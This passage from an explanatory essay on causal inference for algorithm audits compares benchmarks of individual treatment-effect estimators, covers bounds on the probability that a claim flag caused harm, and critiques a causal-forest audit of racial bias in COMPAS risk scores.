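Much of the estimators' failure to beat a guess of zero therefore has little to do with differences between people. Even an unbiased estimate of the average effect is a worse guess than zero whenever the true effect is smaller than the estimate's standard error. In the aspirin trials, aspirin reduced the share of patients who were dead or dependent on others after several weeks or months by about 1.3 percentage points. Even in a balanced, randomised sample, the standard error of that effect would be about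 3 points with 1,000 patients and about 1 point with 8,000. The 20% figure matters more for an audit because it comes from samples with enough information to make an estimate of the average effect useful.

The S-learner with XGBoost probably did so well because it tends to shrink effects towards zero, and an estimate of zero cannot do worse than the baseline. Adding explicit interactions between the treatment and people's characteristics raised its failure rate from 6.3% to 51.8%. S-learners also estimated effects more accurately than T-learners in simulations that pooled seven trials (Bouvier, Chaimani and colleagues, 2024, *Estimating individualized treatment effects using an individual participant data meta-analysis*). But shrinking estimates towards zero could lead an auditor to miss real harm.

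Nine of the 16 models were causal forests, R-learners, DR-learners or forms of double machine learning, which are all in theory protected against errors in the first-stage predictions. Together they came first in about 30% of samples, compared with the 56% expected if all 16 models were equally good. The theory mostly concerns large samples, and more data helped in some cases. On the advertising data, the R-learner with ridge regression came first in 7% of samples of 1,000 people and 26% of samples of 8,000.

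Some of the models were poor choices for samples this small. Double machine learning with XGBoost did worse than an estimate of zero effect almost every time, and a version with an unpenalised linear effect model did so in 94% of samples. Without those two models, the overall failure rate would still be about 57%. Poor settings also explain only part of the failures, since Yu and Sun tuned the ridge and XGBoost meta-learners by cross-validation. They conclude that estimators need tuning for each problem and that analysts should compare them with an estimate of zero where they can.

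### Seventeen methods on two aspirin trials

*Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* avoided confounding by training its models on randomised data. It tested 17 methods on the International Stroke Trial (19,435 patients) and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial (21,106 patients). The researchers fitted each method to two thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest. They also trained the methods on one trial and tested them on the other.

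They used several scores, including the c-for-benefit, which is 0.5 for a model that orders pairs of patients no better than chance. Another was a calibration score. To calculate it, they divided patients into groups by predicted effect and compared each group's average prediction with the effect observed in that group:

$$1-\frac{\sum_k n_k\,|\text{average prediction}_k-\text{observed effect}_k|}{\sum_k n_k\,|\text{overall effect}-\text{observed effect}_k|}.$$

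Here $n_k$ is the number of patients in group k. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the trial's average effect for everyone. The table shows results for death or dependency at six months in the International Stroke Trial.

| Method | c-for-benefit, training | c-for-benefit, test | Calibration, training | Calibration, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner, random forest | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
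| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| T-learner, penalised logistic regression | 0.540 | 0.500 | 0.516 | −2.564 |
| X-learner, BART | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.062 | −0.014 |

The T-learner with random forests ordered 97% of the training comparisons correctly (a score of 0.972) but did no better than chance on new patients. In the test data, its predictions missed the observed group effects by almost seven times as much as predicting the average effect for every group would have. An ordinary forest can nearly memorise its training data, so the drop in score mainly shows that the training score was uninformative. Penalised logistic regression overfitted much less but still did no better than chance in the test data, scoring exactly 0.500.

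A few methods did better. The X-learner with BART had almost the same calibration in both parts of the data, and its predictions were much closer to the observed group effects than the average effect was. This was the best test result among 16 calibration scores, so it may be partly due to luck. The causal forest and the Bayesian causal forest were also stable, with calibration scores near zero. They did about as well as the average effect, which is a good result if aspirin's effect hardly varies.

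None of the 17 methods did well consistently. The results were similar when the researchers trained on European patients and tested on others, and when they trained on one trial and tested on the other. They also repeated the split 1,000 times for a T-learner with logistic regression, so one unlucky split cannot explain that method's failure.

*Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) is the preprint of the study. The version published in 2026 has the same c-for-benefit and calibration figures, and adds results for the X- and DR-learners on a variant of the c-for-benefit that replaces observed outcomes with a model's own predictions. This variant can greatly overstate performance. The T-learner with random forests scored 0.616 on it in the test data, but 0.491 when observed outcomes were used.

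The interpretation also changed. The preprint suggested that overfitting or inadequate model design was the cause. The published version is more cautious and discusses the possibility that there was little real variation to find.

### Did the methods fail, or was there nothing to find?

If aspirin has the same effect on everyone, even a perfect model would score about 0.5, so the test scores alone cannot show that the methods missed anything. The researchers reply that other studies suggest aspirin works differently in some groups, such as women after the menopause, but that evidence is indirect. Their better reply is that the methods estimated substantial differences between patients, which would be false if the effect is the same for everyone. A doctor who relied on false differences to withhold aspirin from patients with a predicted harm would leave them worse off than if everyone got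 it. Similarly, an auditor who relies on false differences will investigate the wrong people.

The c-for-benefit scores are also noisy, and even a perfect model might score only slightly above chance (0.5). Suppose 60% of patients would be dead or dependent without aspirin, and aspirin raises that risk by 5 percentage points for half of the patients and lowers it by 5 for the other half. A model that predicted these effects exactly would have a c-for-benefit of only about 0.53. The test data had roughly 3,000 matched pairs, which gives a standard error of about 0.01. The X-learner's 0.522 is therefore close to what a perfect model would get in this example, but only about two standard errors above chance. The strongly negative calibration scores are a clearer failure, because predicting the average effect for every patient would have avoided them.

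The researchers simulated trials of 20,000 patients in which a logistic formula determined the outcomes. Logistic regression estimated the effects accurately, while causal forests and the T-learner with random forests did poorly. The researchers' plots separated the good models from the bad ones, which offers some reassurance about the evaluation itself. So the methods can work when effects vary and the model has the right form, but an auditor does not know the right form in advance. All the models failed when they were given only characteristics that barely changed the effect.

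Real trials may have that last problem too, since they record only some of the characteristics that might matter. To test the consequences, Cui and Yang took the Tennessee class-size data, added an effect that depended on pupils' race, and left race out of the models. Their goodness-of-fit test rejected all four models, even though the trial had assigned class sizes at random. An auditor without data on a protected characteristic could miss a difference between groups in the same way.

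### Why simulated benchmarks gave better results

Researchers who propose a new estimator usually test it on *semi-synthetic* data, which combine real people's characteristics with simulated outcomes. They know every true effect because they wrote the formula that produces the outcomes, but their choice of formula can also determine which estimator performs best.

In *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth and van der Schaar (2021) examined the most popular of these benchmarks, which uses the records of 747 premature infants. In its formula, the outcome without treatment rises exponentially with a weighted sum of the characteristics, while the outcome with treatment rises linearly. The effect is the difference between the two, so it is complicated. A neural network that predicts both outcomes and subtracts one from the other had clearly beaten causal forests on this benchmark.

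They then added the untreated outcome to the treated one, which made the effect linear. With this one change, the causal forest did best throughout. It estimates the effect directly, which is an advantage when the effect is simpler than the outcomes.

Averaging can hide this sensitivity. The benchmark has 100 simulated versions, and the standard deviation of the true effects ranges from 0.04 to 51.51 across them. A few versions with very large effects therefore dominate the average error, and neural networks happened to do best in those.

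Curth and van der Schaar also looked at a 2016 competition benchmark with 77 simulated settings. The treatment has the same effect on everyone in only two of them, so the benchmark barely penalises estimators for finding differences that don't exist. For an auditor, this may be the most important error to avoid. In one of those two settings, causal forests and R-learners had a clear advantage, and S-learners did better than T-learners. Where effects varied a lot, methods that separately predict outcomes with and without treatment generally did best.

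Yu and Sun's results appear to conflict with those of Miratrix and colleagues, who found that causal forests usually beat the average effect. Differences in how much treatment effects really vary probably also explain much of this conflict. Miratrix and colleagues used simulations in which treatment was random and effects were certain to vary with the recorded characteristics. Yu and Sun used real outcomes, for which effects might vary little, and samples in which treatment depended on people's characteristics.

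*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* tested whether results on semi-simulated data hold on real data, using 19 estimators on 112 semi-simulated and five real datasets. The three estimators with the lowest error on the semi-simulated datasets were the X- and T-learners, both with XGBoost, and DragonNet. None of them was in the top three on real data, where the S-learner with XGBoost came first, as it did in Yu and Sun's benchmark.

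That agreement is useful, but 100 of the 112 semi-simulated datasets are versions of the infant benchmark that Curth and van der Schaar criticised. The scores on real data are noisy and mostly measure how well an estimator ranks people or predicts outcomes. They cannot show whether its estimated effects are the right size for each kind of person.

### When an algorithm chooses who sees an advert

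Both of the large trial-based studies protected their models from hidden confounding, but estimates made from an auditor's log lack that protection. For example, Facebook's system chooses whom to show an advert partly by predicting who will respond, so the people who see it would often have bought more than those who don't, even without seeing it.

*Close Enough?* (2022) compared the results of randomised trials for 1,673 Facebook advertising campaigns with estimates made without using the randomisation. These estimates came from propensity score matching and double machine learning, with more than 5,000 features describing users and experiments. On average, both methods overestimated the adverts' effects by a large amount. The researchers describe their data and models as better than those available to individual advertisers.

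Advertising effects are usually small, so selection bias can easily exceed them. The median increases in the trials were 29%, 18% and 5%, depending on the type of outcome. Suppose an advert raises purchases by 5%, but the system shows it to people who were already 20% more likely to buy. Comparing people who saw the advert with people who didn't would show a 26% increase, mostly because of selection. An analysis that adjusted for three quarters of that selection would still estimate an increase of about 10%, roughly double the true effect.

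A quarter of the trials were too small to detect a 10% increase reliably, so chance could explain the gap in any one campaign, but it is a poor explanation for a large average gap over 1,673 campaigns. These results concern the average effect of each campaign, but they also matter for individual estimates, because if the average of a set of individual estimates is too high, at least some of those estimates must be too high.

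### A software feature that Microsoft released in two ways

Observational estimates can succeed when the records include the reasons for treatment. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a Windows feature that Microsoft switched on for a random 2.6% of devices in an experiment. In a similar sample outside the experiment, users had switched it on themselves on 4.5% of devices, and these users tended to use their devices more.

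The study measured two outcomes. On one, a general measure of performance, all five estimators gave intervals that contained the experimental result. To get these intervals, the researchers dropped the 32% of devices with extreme propensities, carefully tuned the prediction models and averaged over 50 versions of each. With badly tuned models, a doubly robust estimator did no better than a simple comparison of users and non-users.

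No method came close on the second outcome, which was the one the feature targeted. The experiment found that the feature reduced the probability of this outcome by 43%, while the best observational estimate was a 54% reduction. Young and Dillon suspect that an unrecorded factor influenced both the choice to use the feature and the outcome. One useful warning sign was that the recorded characteristics barely predicted the outcome among users of the feature.

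As with offices A and B, sensitivity analysis made the large biased estimate appear more robust than the small accurate one. Under the same assumptions, an unrecorded factor would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome to reduce the biased estimate to zero, compared with 1.3% for the accurate estimate on the general measure.

Young and Dillon then compared conditional effects on the targeted outcome. They used the experiment to divide devices into groups with different effects and estimated the effect in each group from both sources. The table shows the groups with the largest and smallest effects, in percentage points.

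| Group | Experiment | Users' own choice | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect | −46 | −56 | 10 |
| Smallest effect | −23 | −41 | 19 |

The observational data ranked the groups correctly and identified most of the same characteristics as important. This supports using such estimates to rank people, at least when effects are large. But the bias was almost twice as large in the least affected group, so the estimated gap between the two groups was 15 points instead of 23. An auditor who used such estimates to calculate compensation would give the least affected group nearly twice what it was owed.

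## Why a good conditional estimate still does not settle one person's case

Suppose an auditor knows the conditional effect exactly from a huge randomised trial, with no sampling error, bias or dependence on model choice. Among claimants with one particular record, 30% lose their payments if the agency flags them and 20% do if it does not, so the effect is 10 percentage points. Ines is one of these claimants. The agency flagged her claim during the trial, and she lost her payments. The auditor still cannot tell from these figures whether the flag caused her loss.

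### Two populations that fit the same trial

The trial gives the interruption rates with and without a flag, but not how the two outcomes pair up within each person. Here are two possible pairings for 100 claimants with Ines's record.

| Type of claimant | Y(1) | Y(0) | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses payments only if flagged | 1 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Loses payments only if not flagged | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
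| Loses payments either way | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Keeps payments either way | 0 | 0 | 70 | 50 |

In both populations, 30 claimants lose payments if everyone is flagged and 20 do if no one is, so no trial of flags could distinguish the populations. But flags harm 10 people in population A, while in population B they harm 30 and protect 20.

The share harmed cannot fall outside this range. If a share q of claimants lose payments either way, flags harm 0.30 − q and protect 0.20 − q. Neither share can be negative, so q is between 0 and 0.20 and the share harmed is between 10% and 30%. In general, if $p_1$ is the interruption rate with a flag and $p_0$ the rate without one,

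$$\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)\;\le\;\Pr\{Y(1)=1,\,Y(0)=0\}\;\le\;\min(p_1,\;1-p_0).$$

Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that data determine this share exactly only if, for almost every record, the outcome is certain either with the treatment or without it. But more detailed records can narrow the range. Suppose half of the claimants with Ines's record have a support worker. A flag lowers the interruption rate from 30% to 10% for these claimants and raises it from 10% to 50% for the others. The overall rates are still 20% without a flag and 30% with one, but flags must now harm at least 40% of the claimants without a support worker, which is 20% of all claimants with Ines's record.

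Kallus applied this idea to a French trial of counselling for unemployed people, in which public counselling had slightly better results on average than private counselling. When the analysis ignored personal characteristics, the data were consistent with a switch from private to public counselling harming nobody. Including those characteristics raised the lower bound on the share of people harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. The switch would therefore have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work, but the bounds cannot identify them.

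### The probability that the flag was the cause

Because the trial flagged claims at random, Ines is a typical member of the 30 in 100 who lose payments with a flag. The probability that the flag caused her loss is therefore the share harmed divided by 0.30. That is 10/30, or one third, in population A and 30/30, or 1, in population B. In symbols,

$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}\Bigr)\;\le\;\Pr\{Y(0)=0\mid Y(1)=1\}\;\le\;\min\Bigl(1,\;\frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\Bigr).$$

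A court could not use these bounds to decide whether the flag was more likely than not the cause. The lower bound exceeds one half only if a flag more than doubles the interruption rate. The bounds also depend on what the agency records. The probability that the flag was the cause is at least 80% if Ines has no support worker, but could be anything from 0 to 100% if she has one.

The probability is exactly one third if a flag never prevents an interruption, an assumption called *monotonicity*. The assumption fails if even one flag prevents an interruption by leading a reviewer to correct outdated bank details. Oddly, it is in the interest of an agency contesting Ines's claim to argue that its flags never helped anyone, and in Ines's interest to argue that they helped many people.

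Data can refute monotonicity but can confirm it only in extreme cases, such as when nobody loses payments without a flag. A trial refutes it if flags lower the interruption rate in any group, as they did for claimants with a support worker. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes another test, which uses data from ordinary operation. If flags never prevent interruptions, the overall rate must lie between 20% and 30%, however staff choose whom to flag. A rate of 8% would therefore refute monotonicity, while 25% would fit both populations.

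*Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) suggests asking experts for a plausible range for the correlation between the two potential outcomes. With that range, intervals for individual effects were often less than a third as long as those from competing methods. The table shows what the correlation would mean for Ines.

| Correlation between Y(1) and Y(0) | Share harmed | Share protected | Probability that the flag was the cause |
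|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 (lowest possible) | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| 0 | 24% | 14% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 7% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 5% | 49% |
| 0.76 (highest possible) | 10% | 0% | 33% |

A court could reach a different answer if the correlation were 0.5 rather than 0.4, and the paper accepts that data cannot show what the correlation is. An expert who claimed to know it that precisely would be guessing.

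### Prediction intervals for individual effects

An auditor could instead report a range for each person's effect. *Conformal prediction* builds such ranges from any prediction model, and Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, adapted it to individual effects. Suppose the outcome is the benefits paid over six months and the agency flagged claims at random. The method has three steps:

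1. Fit a model to some of the unflagged claimants that predicts a low and a high value of benefits for each record.
2. For the remaining unflagged claimants, measure how far each person's actual benefits fell outside the predicted range.
3. Widen all the ranges by the same amount, just enough to contain the actual benefits of about 95% of those remaining claimants.

The widened range estimates what a flagged claimant would have received without the flag. If the range is £2,500 to £5,500 and the claimant received £3,000, the flag's estimated effect is anywhere from a £2,500 reduction to a £500 increase. When some records are more likely to be flagged than others, the method gives more weight to people whose records are less common in the calibration data than in the target group.

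For a person outside the data, both outcomes are missing. The simplest solution is to build a 97.5% interval for each outcome and subtract one from the other, which makes the resulting interval wider. Lei and Candès also tried a shortcut that builds intervals for people in the data and trains a model to predict the endpoints for others. It reached 95% coverage in their simulations with much shorter intervals, but that coverage isn't guaranteed. In some simulations in *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), the shortcut's coverage was 87% to 90%.

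In a randomised trial, intervals from the methods with a guarantee cover the true effect at least 95% of the time on average over people, even if the prediction model is poor. The methods do not guarantee 95% coverage for each record, and Lei and Candès note that no method can do so with useful intervals without further assumptions. In simulations from *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects*, intervals designed for 90% coverage covered the true effect 94.5% of the time overall but 62.3% in the worst slice of the population. Calibrating each interval on people with similar records raised coverage in the worst slice to 98%, but made 4.7% of the intervals infinitely wide.

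The guarantee also does not apply to people whom an auditor selects because of their outcomes. *Conformalized Lee Inference* (Lee, 2026) states this limit for a conformal method designed for outcomes that are missing for some people, such as the wages of the unemployed. An auditor would look at Ines's case because she lost her payments.

Even valid intervals are often too wide to show whether an effect is positive or negative. In one of Lei and Candès's simulations, the treatment raised the outcome by 1 on average, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. The best possible 95% intervals were 3.92 wide, so they would have excluded zero for fewer than a quarter of people. In the simulated education data that Athey and Wager used, Lei and Candès found intervals entirely above zero only when they lowered the coverage below about 75%, and none entirely below zero even at 50%. In Lee's analysis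 of data from a trial of Job Corps, an American training programme, most of the intervals for the programme's effect on a person's wages included both gains and losses.

The problem is worse for yes-or-no outcomes. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, proved that if the rates with and without treatment are both between 5% and 95%, the only valid 95% interval runs from −1 to 1, which includes every possible effect. This is the correct interval for Ines's record, and a larger trial would not narrow it.

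When an outcome is rare, even a short interval can mislead. Suppose a flag raises the interruption rate from 1% to 3%. The flag can change the outcome for at most 4% of claimants, so an interval containing only 0 is a valid 95% interval for the individual effect. An auditor using that interval could report "no effect" even though the flag tripled the claimants' risk.

### Should harm to individuals affect decisions?

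Researchers disagree about whether the share of people harmed should matter. Mueller and Pearl think it should, and they imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They argue that a policy maker may not care which is true, but a patient who wants the drug only for pain relief would. Kallus agrees that a change with an average effect of zero may still harm some people.

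Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reply that a decision should depend only on the chances of each outcome under each option. On their view, the patient faces a 10% chance of death with or without the drug, whichever story is true, and should take the pain relief. The disagreement is therefore partly about values, namely whether being killed by a drug is worse than dying of the disease.

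Mueller and Pearl also argue that data from ordinary practice can narrow the bounds. In the trial in their main example, 49% of patients survive with a drug and 21% without it, for men and women alike. Outside the trial, 70% of patients choose the drug, and 70% of men survive whether they choose it or not.

The men who avoid the drug and survive are 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. This already accounts for every man who would survive without the drug, so none of the men who choose it would have survived without it. Likewise, none of the men who avoid it would have survived with it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Among women, 27% of those who choose the drug survive and 70% of those who avoid it do. By the same arithmetic, the drug saves 28% of women and kills none.

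Dawid and Senn accept the arithmetic but object to how it is used. They consider a rule, similar to one Mueller and Pearl discussed earlier, that gives a patient the drug only if the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm. Under this rule, men would not get the drug, and 21% of them would survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical. If doctors instead asked each man whether he wanted the drug and followed his choice, 70% would survive. The two sides are close here, since Mueller and Pearl also see the bounds as a reason to look for characteristics that distinguish the people a drug saves from those it kills.

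Dawid and Senn also doubt that trial participants and ordinary patients are similar enough for their data to be combined. They cite an arthritis study with two nearly identical parts, in which patients taking the same drug had different results. Mueller and Pearl concede that taking part in a trial can change how patients respond and that trial participants are a selected group. An agency could do better than most medical researchers by randomising flags for some claims while staff handle similar claims as usual in the same offices and months.

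Suppose that, for claimants with Ines's record, staff normally keep half of the flags and cancel the rest. In the log, 10% of claimants with a flag and 6% of those without one lose payments. The trial rates of 30% and 20% then determine the two missing numbers.

| Staff's usual choice | Share of claims | Interruptions with a flag | Interruptions without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the flag | 50% | 10% (log) | 34% (calculated) |
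| Cancel the flag | 50% | 50% (calculated) | 6% (log) |
| All claims | 100% | 30% (trial) | 20% (trial) |

Flags would harm at least 44% of the claimants whose flags staff cancel, so the overall share harmed is between 22% and 30%, instead of between 10% and 30%. But if staff kept a claimant's flag and the claimant then lost payments, the probability that the flag was the cause could be anything from 0 to 1. The extra data give more information about the population and less about the people whom the agency actually flagged. They also show that flags *protect* those people on average, which could not be seen from the log alone.

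### Two definitions of harm

In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) trace the dispute to two definitions of harm. *Counterfactual harm* occurs when a person does worse with a treatment than they would have done without it. *Interventionist harm* occurs when a person gets a treatment even though people with the same relevant characteristics do worse with it on average. By the second definition, every flag on a record like Ines's is harmful, and the two interruption rates are enough to show this.

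They say they promote neither approach, but most of their objections are to the counterfactual one. If a policy gives extra weight to counterfactual harm, more people will generally die than under a policy that simply minimises deaths. Nobody could check afterwards whether such a policy had achieved its aim, because nobody observes which patients a treatment harmed. They also prove that data from ordinary practice improve decisions based on averages in exactly the cases where those data raise the lower bound on the share harmed, so both sides have reason to collect such data.

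How an auditor weighs harm determines whether the unobservable pairing matters. If the auditor counts each interruption a flag causes as −1 and each one it prevents as +1, populations A and B both score −10 per 100 flags. If the auditor gives caused interruptions three times the weight, A scores −30 and B scores −70, and no trial can show which score is right.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Triage Score*, their work on bail decisions. Their scores can include regret about what would have happened under another decision, such as detaining someone who would not have been rearrested if released. But each score is a sum of separate values, one for each potential outcome, so the expected score depends only on averages that can be estimated from data under unconfoundedness. Such a score therefore cannot weight caused harm three times as heavily as prevented harm while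 ignoring everyone whom the decision does not affect.

Dawid's objection also applies to audits. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he describes the idea that algorithmic fairness needs a counterfactual understanding as another possible danger. His case is strong for decisions about the future, because the agency can decide whether to keep flagging claims like Ines's without knowing whether population A or B is the real one. But compensation depends on what would have happened to Ines without the flag.

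### What a court would need to know

American courts face a similar question in malpractice cases when they decide whether the injury would have occurred "but for" the provider's actions. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that courts can answer it without unobservable pairings. On one interpretation of the case law, a provider is liable only if patients with the injured patient's record would certainly have done well without the treatment and certainly have done badly with it, so even a high probability of causation is not enough. A randomized trial can check both conditions. Ines would lose her case under this standard, because 20% of claimants with her record lose payments without a flag.

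The standard is stricter than a court needs once the injury has happened. If nobody with Ines's record lost payments without a flag, the flag must have caused her loss, even if most flagged claimants kept their payments. Evidence about the 20% who lose payments without a flag could help her more than a better estimate of the conditional effect. Suppose her file shows that her documents were complete and her bank details correct, and that a flag raises the interruption rate among such claimants from 1% to 11%. The conditional effect is still 10 percentage points, but the probability that the flag caused her loss is at least about 91%.

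## A causal-forest audit of the COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Judges use such scores in bail decisions and sometimes in sentencing. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) lists separate scores for any new offence within two years, for a new violent offence, and for misconduct while awaiting trial. Each score runs from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), has not published the full formula, so outside researchers mostly study existing scores.

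Most audits of COMPAS use data that the news organisation ProPublica assembled in 2016 on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, including their COMPAS scores. ProPublica reported that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had been rated as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that people with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) explains that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect rating can meet both standards. Meeting either standard would not show whether race affected anyone's score.

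### Weighting, matching and a forest

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) tries to answer that question with the ProPublica data. The treatment is being Black and the outcome is the score, so Y(1) is the score a person would get if Black and Y(0) is the score they would get otherwise. The data have 60,789 rows, 44.5% of them about Black defendants.

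They took two of their three methods from *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Khademi, Lee and colleagues, 2019). The first, weighting, estimates the average effect of race across all defendants. If Black defendants are younger than others, it gives less weight to young Black defendants and more to young defendants of other races, until the groups have similar ages. The second, matching, estimates the average effect among Black defendants by comparing each with a similar defendant of another race. The third method, a causal forest, makes its own comparisons between defendants with similar records.

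| Method | Effect of being Black | Standard error | Effect of being Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.190 | 0.015 | 0.093 |
| Matching, nearest neighbour | 0.159 | 0.016 | 0.198 |
| Matching, nearest neighbour, close matches only | 0.124 | 0.017 | 0.082 |
| Matching, Mahalanobis distance, close matches only | 0.176 | 0.016 | 0.097 |
| Causal forest | 0.124 | 0.016 | 0.053 |

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that Black defendants get scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. All five estimates are well above zero, but they use the same rows and controls, so any error in those could affect them all. The estimates for Hispanic defendants vary more across methods. The article gives a range of 5% to 9%, which leaves out the matching estimate of 0.198, nearly four times the causal forest estimate.

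### What the percentages measure

The appendix gives the outcome as the score from 1 to 10. Khademi and colleagues explain that the coefficient for such an outcome is in the outcome's own units, so an estimate of 0.124 would mean about an eighth of a point, not 12%. Since the average score is 3.6, the estimates are between 3.5% and 5.3% of the average.

The forest's estimate is probably in points of the risk score. It would mean 12 percentage points if the outcome were a yes-or-no label such as "high risk", which the article uses elsewhere, but with this many rows the standard error would then be about 0.004. The score has a standard deviation of 2.6, which would give a standard error of about 0.021 without controls and somewhat less with them, consistent with the reported 0.016.

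The weighting and matching estimates are harder to interpret because the article describes those methods as logistic regressions on high and low risk. If that description is right, their coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios, and a Black defendant's odds of being labeled high risk are 13% to 21% higher. Either way, the estimates don't mean that the scores themselves are 12% to 19% higher.

### What the estimates hold constant

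According to the article, the estimates control for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. But the variables listed in the appendix don't include prior arrests, charges or income. They include sex, year of birth, marital status, language, the agency involved, legal and custody status, and some details of the assessment. The estimates therefore cannot show that Black defendants score higher than other people with the same criminal record.

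The list also includes a recommended supervision level from 1 to 4, which presumably follows from the score. If it does, controlling for it hides part of the effect of race. If every score had its own supervision level, people with the same level would have the same score, and the estimated effect would be zero however biased the tool was. With four levels for ten scores, some of the effect would remain. A logistic regression on the data gets the risk label right in 86% of rows, which is a sign of this problem because that accuracy is surprisingly high for data that leaves out prior arrests.

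The missing arrests probably make the estimates higher than the effect of race among people with equal criminal records, and the supervision level makes them lower. The article doesn't show which matters more.

The number of rows overstates the number of people because each assessment produces three rows, one each for the risk of reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court. There are only about 20,000 assessments. If the three scores from an assessment always moved together, the forest's standard error should be about 0.028 instead of 0.016. The estimate would still be more than four standard errors above zero. But it averages three different scores, and race may affect them differently.

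### Did the forest find differences between defendants?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use the forest only to estimate averages, as one of three checks on the same conclusion, and publish no estimates for individual defendants. This is a sensible use of the method because a forest does not assume, for example, that scores fall with age in a straight line. A regression that wrongly assumes this can attribute part of an age difference to race.

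They did run the calibration test, though, and got a slope of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.07. They take this as evidence that the forest reasonably captured differences in the effect. The slope is clearly above 0, but it is about six standard errors below 1, so the forest exaggerated the differences by a factor of about 1.7.

Even that may be too favourable. The test predicts each row using trees that were not trained on it, but those trees may have been trained on the other two scores from the same assessment, unless the software kept all three together. The type of score was also one of the forest's inputs, so some of the differences it found may be between the violence score and the court-appearance score rather than between defendants.

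### Why race is a difficult treatment

Nobody can assign a defendant a different race the way an agency can decide not to flag a claim. Some philosophers object that treating race as a cause that can be changed overlooks its social meaning. Han and colleagues respond by studying *perceived* race and drawing conclusions only about groups. A change in perceived race is easier to imagine, but an auditor still has to specify when it happens.

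Whether an auditor should control for a defendant's prior arrests depends on when we imagine the defendant's perceived race changing. If it changes when an official fills in the COMPAS questionnaire, the arrests have already happened, so the auditor should control for them. If it changes when the police first notice the person as a teenager, later arrests may result from how the police perceived the person, and controlling for those arrests removes part of the effect.

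A hypothetical tool adds 0.5 points for each prior arrest and 0.8 points for anyone under 30, and does not use race. In this example, Black defendants of every age have four prior arrests on average, and white defendants have two. Three quarters of the Black defendants and a quarter of the white defendants are under 30.

| Controls | Estimated effect of race | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 points | How far apart are the average scores? |
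| Age | 1.0 point | How far apart are they for people of the same age? |
| Age and prior arrests | 0 | Does the tool score identical records differently? |

All three calculations are correct. An auditor who reports only the last one would clear the tool, even if the extra arrests came entirely from heavier policing. In that case, a Black defendant with four arrests has behaved like a white defendant with two, but the comparison matches him with a white defendant who has four. If the extra arrests reflect more offending, the same 1.0 point means something different, and an auditor cannot tell from the score data which explanation is right.

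*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly argues that both measures in the original dispute, ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's standard, are inappropriate when it is doubtful whether the paths from race to reoffending data are fair.

### A causal effect of zero from the same data

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) divides the racial gap into three parts. The *direct effect* is how the score changes if the tool sees a different race but the same record. The *indirect effect* comes from changes that race makes to the record, such as more arrests. The *spurious effect* comes from causes that race and the score share, such as where a person was born.

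Data usually cannot determine these parts exactly, so the method looks for the range of values that could have produced the data. This is called *partial identification*. It has three steps:

1. Use an algorithm to learn which diagrams of cause and effect fit the data.
2. Discard diagrams that contradict background knowledge, such as any in which prior arrests change a person's race.
3. Draw thousands of possible versions of the hidden causes that reproduce the data, calculate the effect in each, and report the middle 95%.

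In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true effects. For the ProPublica data, the researchers reduced every variable to two values, such as whether a defendant had more than two prior arrests and whether the score was above 5. They allowed for hidden shared causes wherever these could exist. The resulting diagram has no causal path from race to the score, directly or through prior arrests or the charge.

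The direct and indirect effects of race are therefore exactly zero, but only because of the diagram. The spurious effect is between 23.5 and 27.7 percentage points. This range adds little, as the definition shows. With A equal to 1 for Black defendants and 0 for others, and Y equal to 1 for a score above 5,

$$\text{spurious effect}=\Pr\{Y(0)=1\mid A=1\}-\Pr\{Y(0)=1\mid A=0\}.$$

If race has no causal path to the score, Y(0) is the actual outcome, and the spurious effect equals the raw gap. That gap is 25.4 points, since about 49% of Black defendants and 23.5% of others scored above 5.

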